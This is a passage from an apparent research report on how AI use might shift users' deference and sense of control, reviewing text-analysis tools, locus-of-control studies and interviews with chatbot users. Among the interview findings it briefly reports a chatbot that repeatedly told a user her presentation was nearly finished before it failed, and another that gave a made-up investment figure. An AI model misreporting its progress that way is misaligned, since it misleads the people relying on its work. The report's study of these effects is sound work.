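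CAVE scores explanations of good and bad events separately, which would help because people are quicker to blame an assistant after a failure. But it only works when people explain events, and someone who simply follows advice may never explain anything. It is also slow, because human raters have to find and score every explanation.

Word-count dictionaries are much faster. The best known, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), sorts words into categories and calculates the percentage of a text in each. Other researchers have built dictionaries of agentic words, such as active verbs and adjectives about achievement. In *Semantic Agency Patterns Signal Depressive Experiences*, Witkowska, Beneda and colleagues (2026) point out that such dictionaries give a word the same weight wherever it appears and can misread negation and words with several meanings. For example, a dictionary that includes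 "decide" would count it in both "I decided" and "I couldn't decide".

Word counts can fail even when the dictionary seems well suited to the task. Witkowska and colleagues cite a study by Kross and colleagues in which human readers' ratings of people's Facebook posts predicted how those people said they felt, but the number of emotion words in the posts didn't.

### BERTAgent

BERTAgent is a language model that scores how agentic a sentence is, from about −1 to 1. Nikadon, Suitner and colleagues (2025), in *BERTAgent*, started from an existing model called RoBERTa and trained it further on texts that people had rated for agency. In four validation studies, its scores agreed more closely with other measures of agency than those of earlier tools did, and were better separated from measures of other things. BERTAgent's *Tutorial* gives sample scores, including these:

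| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| striving to achieve my goals | 0.73 |
| struggling to achieve my goals | −0.67 |
| this politician runs for office and he will lead us | 0.58 |
| We will lead our way out of trouble | 0.49 |
| They are submissive | −0.68 |
| They submitted to his will | −0.08 |
| They submitted a paper | 0.04 |

BERTAgent handles context that a dictionary would miss, such as the difference between striving and struggling. But it scores how agentic a sentence is and doesn't identify who has the agency. The sentence about the politician gets a high score although the writer is among the people he will lead. A user who wrote "Claude will lead me through this" might get a high score for the same reason. And "They submitted to his will", the sample closest to describing deference, scores almost the same as a sentence about submitting a paper.

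A low score can also come from distress. Witkowska and colleagues applied BERTAgent to 17,664 tweets and 3,033 Reddit posts about the months after childbirth. Two psychologists read 2,000 of the tweets and marked those in which the writer described her own current symptoms of depression. For each 10-point drop in agency, on a scale from −100 to 100, the odds that a tweet was marked were about 50% higher, controlling for emotion words and uses of "I". Posts with more negative emotion words also had lower agency scores, with correlations of −0.43 on Twitter and −0.48 on Reddit.

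Scores also varied by topic and platform. Tweets about fitness averaged 12.4 and tweets about personal experiences of depression −11.7. The overall average was −2.0 on Twitter and −5.8 on Reddit, where writers disclosed more about themselves. If a user moved from asking Claude about exercise to asking about depression, her score could fall by more than 20 points without any change in how much she deferred.

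It also matters whether people express agency through word meaning or grammar, because "it told me to" and "I decided" differ partly in their grammatical subject. Beneda, Kowalski and Witkowska (2026), in *Words without power*, gave 587 people across two studies a writing task and measured their mood and self-esteem. People with lower mood or self-esteem used words with less agentic meanings, but their grammar did not differ in the same way.

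There is some evidence that grammar reflects a feeling of power. Simchon, Hadar and Gilead (2023), in *A computational text analysis investigation*, analysed texts by 835 people who had recalled having either more or less power over others, and found that the type of memory affected how agentive their language was. Among 2.7 million social media users, those with more followers also used more agentive language. However, power over other people differs from control over one's own decisions, and a difference found across millions of users may be far too small to use for judging any one of them.

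Other tools do record who has agency. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* describes a lexicon by Sap and colleagues that rates how much agency nearly 2,000 verbs give their subject. For example, someone who "searched" for a thing has more agency than someone who "waited" for it. *The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)* instead uses grammar, giving agency to the subject of a clause in relation to its object. That method would assign agency to Claude in "Claude told me to leave", but would still assign agency to the user in "I followed Claude's advice".

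*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to see which words produce a BERTAgent score. The method starts from a neutral input, changes it step by step into the real sentence, and adds up how much each word moves the score at each step. The contributions of all the words sum to the sentence's score if the neutral input scores zero. An analyst could use this to find that a high score came from "decided", but would still have to read the sentence to see whether the user or Claude decided.

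### Word embeddings and language models

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Deng and Li (2026) used embeddings in *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* to score posts on a Chinese fitness app. To measure commitment to a goal, for example, they averaged the lists for words such as "persistence" and "determination", did the same for words such as "delay" and "hesitation", and drew a line between the two averages. They then averaged the lists for the words in a user's posts for the week and calculated where the result fell along that line.

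For two other concepts, they compared the scores with the judgements of three human readers:

| Concept | Embedding method: correlation with readers | Dictionary: correlation with readers | Posts the dictionary could score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific goals | 0.895 | 0.733 | 32.4% |
| Physical and emotional state | 0.850 | 0.161 | 9.7% |

The dictionary method used the same word lists but needed exact matches, so it could not score most posts, whereas the embedding method scored all of them.

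The program's scores agreed closely with readers' judgements but were only weakly related to behaviour. Across almost 2.7 million weekly observations, the raw correlation with how long people exercised that week was −0.07 for specific goals and −0.03 for confidence in one's own ability. Deng and Li found associations with later exercise in more detailed statistical models. As with the Facebook sentences, a program can reproduce how people read a text even when its scores indicate little about the person who wrote it.

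The method is also badly suited to detecting deference, because averaging the words in a text discards their order. "I told Claude to decide" and "Claude told me to decide" would get nearly the same score. Deng and Li also removed single-character Chinese words before scoring, which would have removed 我, the word for "I".

Large language models read words in order and can distinguish those two sentences. Researchers can also give them a written definition of deference instead of thousands of labelled examples, much as Sharma and colleagues did for conversations with Claude. But Deng and Li warn that their answers can change with the wording of the instructions or an update to the model. If a company updated its rating model in June, its users might all seem more deferential that month.

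## Locus of control before and after writing with AI

Rouhizadeh and colleagues compared Facebook posts with a questionnaire that each person answered once, so their results cannot show whether anyone's sense of control changed. In *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control*, Fu, Antone and colleagues (2025) gave 462 people a locus-of-control questionnaire before and after they wrote a LinkedIn summary, about three quarters of them with an AI assistant. The AI users' scores barely changed, and the change did not differs significantly from that of people who wrote alone. Employed people took more of their text from the assistant than others did, yet they shifted slightly towards internal control. If locus of control indicated deference, they should have shifted towards external control.

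### Rotter, Levenson and the drift towards external control

The psychologist Julian Rotter published the best-known locus-of-control questionnaire in 1966. It has 29 pairs of statements, and people choose the one in each pair that they agree with more. One pair blames misfortune either on bad luck or on people's own mistakes. In another, people choose between saying that what happens to them is their own doing and saying that they sometimes lack control over where their life is going. Six of the pairs are there only to disguise the purpose of the test. The score is the number of times people choose the external statement, such as the one about bad luck or lack of control, in the other 23 pairs.

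Rotter's scale groups luck, fate and other people together as outside forces. In the early 1970s Hanna Levenson separated other people from luck and fate, using eight statements each for internal control, "powerful others" and chance. She reasoned that people who think bosses and officials run their lives still see the world as orderly and may get what they want by pleasing them, an option that people who think everything depends on luck don't have.

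An assistant fits Levenson's category of "powerful others" better than "chance", but still poorly. Levenson's statements are about people whose wishes one has to satisfy, and Claude can't fire a user or refuse her a loan. A user who follows its advice because she finds it sensible may feel that nobody has power over her, and score as internal. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025) describes two other ways to divide the concept. Palenzuela's measure distinguishes the influence of an external agent from luck, helplessness and an unresponsive environment, and an assistant could count as such an agent. Paulhus's "spheres of control" give separate scores for personal efficacy, relationships and politics, with ten statements for each. Separate scores would help identify a user who lets Claude settle her arguments with her husband but ignores its advice about work.

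Young Americans' locus of control was becoming more external long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. *It's Beyond My Control* (2004), by Jean Twenge, Liqing Zhang and Charles Im, combined 97 samples totaling 18,310 college students from 1960 to 2002. The average student in 2002 had a more external score than 80% of students in the early 1960s, a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations. Twenge and her colleagues linked the shift to growing cynicism, individualism and self-serving bias.

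That drift is about 0.02 standard deviations a year. If it continued at the same pace, a company that compared its users in 2022 with similar people in 2026 would find the 2026 group about 0.08 standard deviations more external, even if its assistant had no effect.

### Locus of control and trust in automation

If people with an external locus of control follow machines' advice more readily, a locus-of-control questionnaire could help identify those at risk of deferring. In *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, Sharan and Romano (2020) tested this with a card game. Players saw four cards numbered from 0 to 9 and guessed whether a fifth, face-down card was higher or lower than the fourth. In each of ten rounds, an arrow suggested an answer. The experimenters told 57 players that the suggestions came from earlier participants and 56 that they came from an AI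 algorithm, though the software picked them at random.

Players with a more internal locus of control matched the suggestions slightly less often, with a correlation of −0.17 across both groups, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. With 113 players, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.34 to just above zero. After controlling for five personality traits, the *p*-value was 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Players with a more internal locus of control also reported trusting the suggestions less, and that result was statistically significant (a standardised coefficient of −0.27, *p* = 0.016).

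A bigger problem is that players did not follow the AI on average, so the game reveals little about who defers to AI. The arrows were random, so someone who ignored them would still match five out of ten on average. Players in the AI group matched 5.02, and those who thought the suggestions came from people matched 4.58. Within the AI group, players who reported less trust even matched more suggestions (5.40) than those who reported more trust (4.59).

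*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which a related trait, people's general propensity to trust, did not predict how much they relied on AI assistance.

Most of the recent research concerns attitudes instead of behaviour, and there internals tend to look more favourable to AI:

- Rahman, AlShakhsi and colleagues (2025), in *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI*, surveyed 639 people in British and Arab samples. Internals accepted AI more, though personality had less influence overall than the researchers expected.
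- *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports the same association among 543 people from several countries. Part of it came from a tendency among internals to neglect AI's dangers.
- *A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI* (2025) followed 1,226 people in Finland from 2021 to 2024. Internals were more positive about AI in medicine and the armed forces, but there was no such link in the other ten fields, which included education and recruitment.
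- PsyPost's *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* describes a survey in which British and Arab internals were more likely to see AI as good for their well-being.

The correlations between locus of control and fear of AI are close to zero. *From Locus of Control to Fear* (Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,849 young adults in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine. Fear of robots and AI correlated at 0.04 with internal control and 0.11 with external control. The paper also cites Sharan and Romano's experiment as evidence that people with an internal locus of control trust AI more, but that experiment found the opposite.

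A user who feels in control of her life might like AI because she expects to overrule it when it is wrong, so a favourable attitude is weak evidence of deference. Control over the particular assistant may matter more than a general sense of control over life. *Interactions With Smart Machines* (Cvetkovic, 2025) describes an experiment in which 828 Finnish adults considered assistants they might have at work. They trusted both human and AI assistants more when they had control over them.

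### Writing a LinkedIn summary with GPT-4

Fu and colleagues recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half worked full-time, 18.2% worked part-time, and 16.9% were looking for work. The other 14.9% included homemakers, retirees and people about to start a job.

Participants first rated the four statements of the IE-4 questionnaire from 1 to 5. Two are internal ("I'm my own boss" and "If I work hard, I will succeed") and two are external (other people mainly determine what one does, and fate often gets in the way of one's plans). Participants then submitted their current LinkedIn summary, if they had one, and read that a detailed profile could raise their salary by 2 to 8%. After that, they wrote a new summary of five to seven sentences and rated the four statements again.

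The researchers randomly assigned each person to write alone or with one of three versions of GPT-4: default, "internal" or "external". They instructed the internal version to write in the first-person active voice with a positive, conversational tone, and the external version to write in the third-person passive voice with a formal, neutral tone. Whenever the writer stopped typing, the assistant suggested up to two short sentences in grey. The writer could press a key to accept them word by word, ask for another suggestion or keep typing.

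Fu and colleagues measured reliance as the number of characters the assistant wrote divided by all the characters in the finished summary. They measured the shift in locus of control as the change in the average of the four ratings, where a positive number means a move towards internal control.

| Group | Share of AI-written text | Shift in locus of control | Minutes spent writing |
|---|---|---|---|
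| Employed | 0.554 | +0.048 | 4.77 |
| Not employed | 0.469 | −0.03 | 5.17 |
| Default assistant | 0.604 | – | 4.36 |
| Internal assistant | 0.561 | +0.06 | 4.04 |
| External assistant | 0.443 | −0.02 | 5.48 |
| No assistant | 0 | – | 5.54 |

Employed participants differed significantly from the others in both shift (*p* = 0.034) and reliance (*p* = 0.023). But the shifts were very small. Moving one step on one of the four statements changes a person's average by 0.25. The employed group's shift of +0.048 is therefore equivalent to about one in five of them moving one step on one statement while the rest didn't change their answers. The shift of −0.03 among people without jobs is equivalent to about one in eight moving one step in the opposite direction.

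The smaller of the two shifts, −0.03 among participants who were not employed, could easily be chance. There were about 147 of them, and their shifts had a standard deviation of 0.39, so the margin of error is roughly 0.06 either way. The data therefore establish that people without jobs changed differently from employed people, but not that they lost any sense of control. Fu and colleagues also report a medium-sized gap (*d* = 0.58), which seems to apply only to people who used the internal assistant. The averages for the whole sample imply a gap of about 0.22.

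The data also don't show that AI caused the difference. The shifts for employed and other participants apparently include the people who wrote alone, and Fu and colleagues found no significant difference between writing alone and writing with any of the assistants. Describing a career may by itself encourage people who have a job and discourage people who are looking for one. Fu and colleagues note that such writing can be empowering but can also make people dwell on their shortcomings.

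AI could still have an effect that the study missed. If the four groups were about equal in size, the difference between AI and no AI had to be at least 0.11 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A difference of 0.11 would require about four in ten people to move an extra step on one statement, which is a lot to expect from five minutes of writing.

### More reliance, more internal control

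A company using this questionnaire to detect deference would have looked for people whose locus of control became more external. It would have found them mainly in the group that took less of its text from the assistant.

One explanation is that a high share of AI text isn't a sign of deference. According to the researchers' reading of the logs, employed participants often rejected suggestions until they got one they liked, or wrote the sentence themselves and went back to the assistant for the next. A summary written this way can be mostly AI text and still say exactly what the writer wants. Participants without jobs seemed more passive and tended to accept most suggestions after the first sentence, which is hard to reconcile with their lower share of AI text. Fu and colleagues describe these observations as interpretive, not systematic.

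The count can also miss deference. If a writer deletes the suggestion "I thrive in fast-paced environments" and types "I love working under pressure", she typed every character herself, but the idea came from the assistant.

The group averages may also hide the opposite pattern among individuals. Fu and colleagues report no correlation between how much each person relied on the assistant and how much that person's score changed. All the numbers in the table below are invented, but each group's two halves average out to roughly what the experiment found.

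| | Share of AI-written text | Shift in locus of control |
|---|---|---|
| Employed, relied less | 0.35 | +0.10 |
| Employed, relied more | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Not employed, relied less | 0.27 | +0.02 |
| Not employed, relied more | 0.67 | −0.08 |

People who relied more on the assistant may have become less internal than others in the same position, even though the group with higher average reliance moved towards internal control. The published averages cannot rule this out. To test it, the researchers would need to compare individuals with the same employment status and the same assistant.

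### The assistant's words in the finished text

A detector that reads the summaries themselves would have a different problem, because the AI wrote much of the wording. One participant without a job submitted the sentence "External factors have significantly influenced my career trajectory." This closely resembles what the researchers had told the external assistant to write, so it may not mean that the participant felt little control. An employed participant's summary contains a similar sentence, between sentences about her social work degree and raising her daughter.

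The effect on a score could be large. Suppose a woman makes herself the subject of 80% of her sentences when she writes alone, while the external assistant makes her the subject of 10% of its sentences and the internal assistant 95% (these percentages are invented). If she accepts the average share of text from each assistant, her summary will score 49% with the external one and 88% with the internal one, even if her sense of control is the same in both cases.

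Fu and colleagues found that employed participants started more sentences with "I" and took this as evidence of a stronger sense of self. However, employed participants also used more AI text, and the internal assistant writes in the first person, so it may have written some of those sentences.

The instructions to the external assistant also conflate grammar with beliefs about control. "I was promoted twice in three years" is passive, but readers wouldn't take it to mean that the writer felt powerless. Participants accepted less text from the external assistant than from the other two, perhaps because they disliked presenting their careers as the work of outside forces. They may equally have thought that third-person passive sentences sound odd in a personal profile.

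Removing the assistant's text would help, and Fu and colleagues' software could identify that text because it counted the characters the assistant had written. A company that reads emails or chat messages usually has no such record of what a user pasted in. Even with a perfect record, removing 44% of a six-sentence summary would leave about three sentences, far short of the 500 words per person that Jaidka and colleagues required. The assistant would also have influenced those sentences, since the writer composed them to fit around its suggestions.

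### Can a trait scale register five minutes of writing?

Rotter described locus of control as a generalised expectancy, a belief that people build up over many experiences. Scores on a scale designed to measure such a stable belief should not change much between two sittings on the same afternoon.

Even the tiny shift among employed participants looks too fast to be a real change in this belief. Kerbage and colleagues' sample answered the same four statements in Arabic, and their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.70 when averaged as Fu and colleagues averaged them. On that basis, a shift of 0.048 would be about 0.07 standard deviations. American students took three or four years to shift that much in the period Twenge and her colleagues studied. The comparison is rough because the samples and scales differ, but a passing change of mood seems more likely than five minutes of writing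 changing this belief as much as several years did.

The message about salaries may also have influenced the second set of answers. All participants read that a better profile could earn them more money, and a few minutes later they rated "If I work hard, I will succeed" again. Memory would instead reduce any change between the two sets, because someone who remembers giving a 4 the first time may give another 4 to be consistent.

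The IE-4 is also too short to measure small changes well. Kerbage and colleagues report a reliability (Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how closely the answers to related statements agree) of 0.62 for the two internal statements and 0.45 for the two external ones. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. One external statement is about other people and the other is about fate, so Levenson would have put them on different scales. If an assistant made users feel that others determined what they did, probably only their answer to one of the four statements would change, and averaging all four would shrink that change to a quarter of its size.

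The scale is even less useful for judging one person. Shifts across the whole sample had a standard deviation of 0.35. If most of that is ordinary inconsistency, a single user's score would have to shift by about 0.7 before anyone could be confident that she had changed. That shift is about fourteen times the average among employed participants, and it would take nearly three steps in the same direction across four statements.

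### What a longer study would need

Two recent experiments followed people for longer, though neither answers the question. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group used a model with access to their earlier conversations, another used one with access to their survey answers, and a third used one without access to either. Neither kind of personalisation changed self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do things, which is related to locus of control. But everyone talked to AI, so the experiment cannot show whether talking to AI changes self-efficacy. Participants in all three groups reported becoming more willing to take the model's advice over the five days.

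*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups for five weeks in 2024. One group of 89 people used an assistant for at least ten minutes a day to talk about personal matters, while a comparison group of 60 used the internet and AI as usual. The researchers measured locus of control in the screening survey, where the two groups had almost the same average, but not in the weekly surveys. Measuring it again at the end would have directly tested whether regular use shifts it.

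That test could still have detected only a fairly large effect. The table shows how many people each of two groups would need for an 80% chance of detecting a shift, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between people's scores at the start and the end. The last column allows for a quarter of participants dropping out, as happened in Chandra and colleagues' study.

| Shift caused by the assistant (standard deviations) | People needed per group | People to recruit per group |
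|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,200 | 4,270 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,070 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 270 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 120 |

With 149 people in total, Chandra and colleagues could have reliably detected a shift of about 0.33. Detecting a shift of 0.1, which would equal about five years of the drift among American students, would require more than 2,000 people.

Finding people who don't use AI is getting harder. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults reported using it every day. Researchers might instead randomly assign regular users to stop for two months or to continue, then compare the two groups. People willing to give up an assistant may be unusually independent of it, but random assignment would spread them across both groups.

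Such a study would also need a better questionnaire than the IE-4. Levenson's separate scales would show whether any change was in beliefs about powerful others or about luck. The researchers could also add statements about the assistant itself, such as "When I disagree with the assistant, I usually end up doing what it suggests." The study should also measure deference directly, for example by giving participants some wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

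To test wording as well, the researchers could ask participants each week to describe a recent decision whose outcome they don't yet know. The text box would have no assistant and would block pasting, so participants would type the descriptions themselves. After a few weeks, the researchers could compare the descriptions with both the questionnaire and the record of who followed the wrong advice.

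## What regular AI users say about their own control

Locus-of-control questionnaires do not mention AI, so researchers have also asked regular users how it has affected their control over their lives. Daily users in one study often said they had gained control, but a quarter of the young adults in another said they were dependent on chatbots. When researchers compared people's accounts with their chat histories, most people had misjudged which kind of help they asked for most often. Users' accounts help explain why they keep using AI, but they are weak evidence that it isn't harming them.

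### Daily users who feel more capable

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore from April to June 2025. Participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then spent about two hours with an interviewer at home or at work. Twelve had a second interview. Google funded the study and employs several of its authors.

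Participants most often said that AI had made them more capable, in five ways:

| Kind of agency | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Finish tasks | Fixing a door after sending ChatGPT a photo of it |
| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Talking through philosophical questions |
| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | Calming down enough to judge a situation |
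| Relational | Deal with other people | Preparing for an interview by analysing the other person's LinkedIn profile |
| Structural | Navigate institutions | Learning enough about autism to question a son's clinicians |

These gains concern what people can do, which is different from who makes their decisions. Angela, an American with several jobs and little support from friends or family, credited a chatbot with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. She may well have gained control over her life, even if she did it by following the chatbot's advice.

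Beacock and colleagues conclude that people keep using chatbots because of these perceived gains, even when they don't trust the answers. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and escape a religious cult. A medical student whose chatbot had given him a made-up investment figure said, "It isn't supposed to be reliable." But the researchers recruited people who used chatbots daily and would have missed anyone who quit after a failure like Rhonda's, so the interviews don't show how people usually react to errors.

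People with unpredictable lives, such as Angela, reported the largest gains in their sense of control. Isaac, a young man in Singapore who had long felt in control of his life, said AI hadn't changed that. Participants who doubted their own judgement were often more deferential to the chatbot, even when they felt more capable overall. Lila, for example, kept revising work emails with ChatGPT because she assumed its versions were better, then berated herself for wasting time. A company that looked only for users who felt less capable could therefore miss some of the most deferential ones.

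### Young adults who call themselves dependent

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed somewhat or strongly that they were dependent on chatbots.

Participants described using AI out of habit, using it to save time, and letting it do their thinking. A programmer reported now mostly reviewing code instead of writing it. One person let a chatbot choose restaurants, and another consulted it about "work, health, and life decisions". A third felt a need to talk to a chatbot before deciding anything. Some participants described dependence they had seen in others, including a parent who had asked AI when the children should get up and go to bed.

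Participants also answered questions from the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, the Affective Dependence Scale, the AI Dependence Scale and a measure of addiction to generative AI. Even the people who called themselves dependent had overall scores on the "disagree" side of every dependence measure. The table gives each group's median answer to some of the statements. Higher numbers mean stronger agreement.

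| Statement | Correlation with calling oneself dependent | Dependent group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| I always need AI chatbots to be available | 0.50 | 2.5 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |
| I become fully absorbed when using them | 0.46 | 3 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| I rely too much on them | 0.44 | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| I am emotionally dependent on them | 0.39 | 1 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |
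| I find it difficult to control my use | 0.34 | 1 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |

The correlations mean that people who felt more dependent tended to give higher answers, so the scales could help rank users. But a cut-off at the midpoint would miss many who consider themselves dependent.

Part of the mismatch may come from what people meant by "dependent". The questionnaire's description of dependence included harmless cases, such as needing glasses to see, so a person could say they were dependent on AI and still deny relying on it "too much". At least half of the dependent group also gave the lowest possible rating for difficulty controlling their use. They may have felt free to stop at any time, but that doesn't mean they were making their own decisions while using AI.

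The dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. Session length hardly differed between them.

### People who ask AI for a verdict

In ancient Greece, people travelled to Delphi to ask an oracle about their future. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, use the word for an AI that someone asks to settle a subjective personal question. They distinguish such requests from those that leave the judgement to the user:

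| Topic | Asking for a verdict | Asking for help with one's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Does this text mean she is upset? | What are some ways to read this text? |
| Right and wrong | Was my manager unfair to me? | What would make the criticism fair or unfair? |
| Choosing what to do | Plan my evening for me | What could I do this evening? |
| Expressing oneself | Write a text cancelling dinner | Make my draft sound warmer |

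The researchers had a language model sort messages from two public collections of AI conversations. People asked for a verdict in over 90% of personal questions about what to believe (the first two rows) and in about 45% of those about choosing what to do.

The researchers also analysed 140,834 messages that 52 regular users had donated from their chat histories. The odds that the same person would phrase a personal question as a request for a verdict rose by about 40% a year. However, these requests did not increase significantly as a share of all the users' messages.

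Before seeing the analysis, participants ranked eight kinds of help by how often they asked AI for each. Only 12 of the 52 correctly identified the most frequent, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing. As a group, they ranked asking AI to make a decision third, although it was the most common, and ranked asking it to lay out different perspectives second, when it was the second least common.

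Some participants may have understood the categories differently from how the model applied them. Almost all participants accepted the model's analysis as accurate, but this is weak evidence that it was, because people who readily accept an AI's judgments may also accept its judgments about themselves.

The analysis prompted people to reconsider their behaviour, which is relevant to whether they would endorse it on reflection. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Nineteen said they intended to ask AI for fewer verdicts. Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, while 25 thought they used it about the right amount.

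Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether people followed the answers or still regarded the decisions as their own, but other studies provide partial evidence. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which people reported following AI advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, people tended to regard work as theirs when they had led the process or rejected bad suggestions, but not when they had only approved what AI produced. One said they were "in the loop" but not "in charge". If personal decisions work the same way, a user who argues with Claude about leaving her job would feel the decision was hers, while one who accepts its first answer might not.

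In the ownership survey, only 42% of respondents said that, without AI, they could definitely have done the task they felt most ownership of. For a task that didn't feel like theirs, 63% said so. The 64 respondents were mostly heavy AI users recruited through the researchers' networks and social media, so these percentages may not hold more widely.

### Does feeling capable rule out harm?

There are good reasons to believe users who say they have gained control. They know their own goals, and many point to specific results, such as a better job or a correct diagnosis. People can also respect an AI's advice without following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot, with another person, or not at all. Participants judged the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than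 the human adviser, but donation decisions did not differ between the groups.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews that an AI interviewer conducted with 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. Of these users, 81% thought AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted from it. About 22% worried about losing autonomy, and people who valued a benefit often feared the corresponding harm. Of those who mentioned benefits for learning, 91% had experienced them, while 46% of those worried about losing mental abilities had seen it happen first-hand. But Anthropic interviewed people who had found Claude useful enough to keep using. People also notice a new skill more easily than the gradual loss of an old one, which may only become apparent when the assistant is unavailable.

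Experiments have found such losses. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then removed it without warning. In their analysis of 585 people from the second experiment, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, while the others solved 77%. People who had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had mainly asked for hints. People chose how to use the assistant, so this last comparison doesn't show that asking for answers caused the difference.

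Users' confidence can also come from the assistant's tone. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence the AI expressed, even after the AI was gone. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that the chat format creates an illusion of control, because users can type anything they like but get little indication that they can dispute the answer. This is an argument about design and does not rest on measurements of what users feel.

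Together with Lila's account, these findings make it hard to treat users' reports of agency as proof that they are unharmed. They don't establish that harm is common among people who feel more capable. How reassuring such a report is depends on how often harmed users say the same thing. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 daily users defer unhealthily, and 72 of the other 80 say AI has given them more control. If 16 of the 20 also say so, then 18% of the people reporting more control defer unhealthily, barely below the 20% in the whole group. If only 6 of the 20 say so, the figure falls to 8%. None of the three studies of users' accounts measured the real numbers.

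### Evidence that would settle the question

One way to test whether AI gives people a sense of control is to see whether they feel less autonomous and competent without it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. At the end of the two weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in how autonomous or competent they felt. Two weeks after that, the two-week group felt more autonomous and more competent than the one-day group, by about 0.18 standard deviations on each measure.

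This result is evidence against the idea that users' sense of control depends on having AI available. But 183 people did not answer the final survey, and more of them came from the one-day group. Those who gave up AI for two weeks may also just have been proud of managing it. And the experiment measured how autonomous people felt, not whether they made more decisions for themselves.

Researchers would therefore need to compare how much control people feel they have with what they can do unaided. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) made part of that comparison in a course on mathematical proofs. Students who received AI support earlier got higher homework marks while they had it, but their scores on an exam without it were not significantly different. Users who report large gains have probably become more capable if they also do better than similar people when AI is unavailable.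 If they do no better, the gain depends on the assistant. Like needing glasses, that may be harmless for someone who always has the assistant available.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* suggests another test for personal decisions, which have no correct answer. Participants ranked three similarly attractive stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a preassigned ranking, and ranked them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to participants' circumstances, the share who reconsidered rose from 35% to 59%. Participants also reported feeling more influenced, so people can sometimes notice an influence if asked about it directly.

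Researchers could run a similar experiment with regular users who have said how much control AI has given them. If those who report the largest gains adopt the assigned recommendation as often as everyone else, their sense of control is poor evidence of who makes their decisions. One session is enough for this comparison, but testing gains that people attribute to months of use would require a longer study. After participants choose, researchers could tell them that the recommendation was arbitrary and ask whether they still stand by their choice. Someone who then changes her mind has deferred in a way she rejects on reflection, however capable she felt.

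## Intentional binding in autopilot supervision

People's accounts of how much control they have can be wrong, so psychologists also measure the feeling of agency indirectly, through intentional binding. They treat a shorter apparent delay between an action and its effect as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency. In a flight simulator, people showed less binding the more of the work an autopilot did. But binding can also appear when a person does nothing, so it is a disputed measure of agency even in the simulator. Researchers have also found it only over delays of a few seconds, which makes it a poor measure for someone who acts on an assistant's advice days later.

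### Timing a keypress and a tone

The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and his colleagues introduced the measure in 2002. A participant watches a Libet clock, a small on-screen clock whose hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds. She presses a key whenever she likes and hears a tone a quarter of a second later. She then reports where the hand was when she pressed the key or, in other trials, when she heard the tone.

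People also misjudge the timing of single events, so experimenters run baseline trials with only a keypress or only a tone. They then measure how much a person's error changes when the keypress causes the tone. The errors in this table are invented, but the shifts are the averages that *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) reports from Haggard's experiment. A minus sign means the person placed the event too early.

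| Event | Error when it happens alone | Error when the press causes the tone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypress | −10 ms | +5 ms | +15 ms |
| Tone | +20 ms | −26 ms | −46 ms |

The keypress seems to happen 15 milliseconds later than it does and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so the 250-millisecond interval between them seems to last 189 milliseconds.

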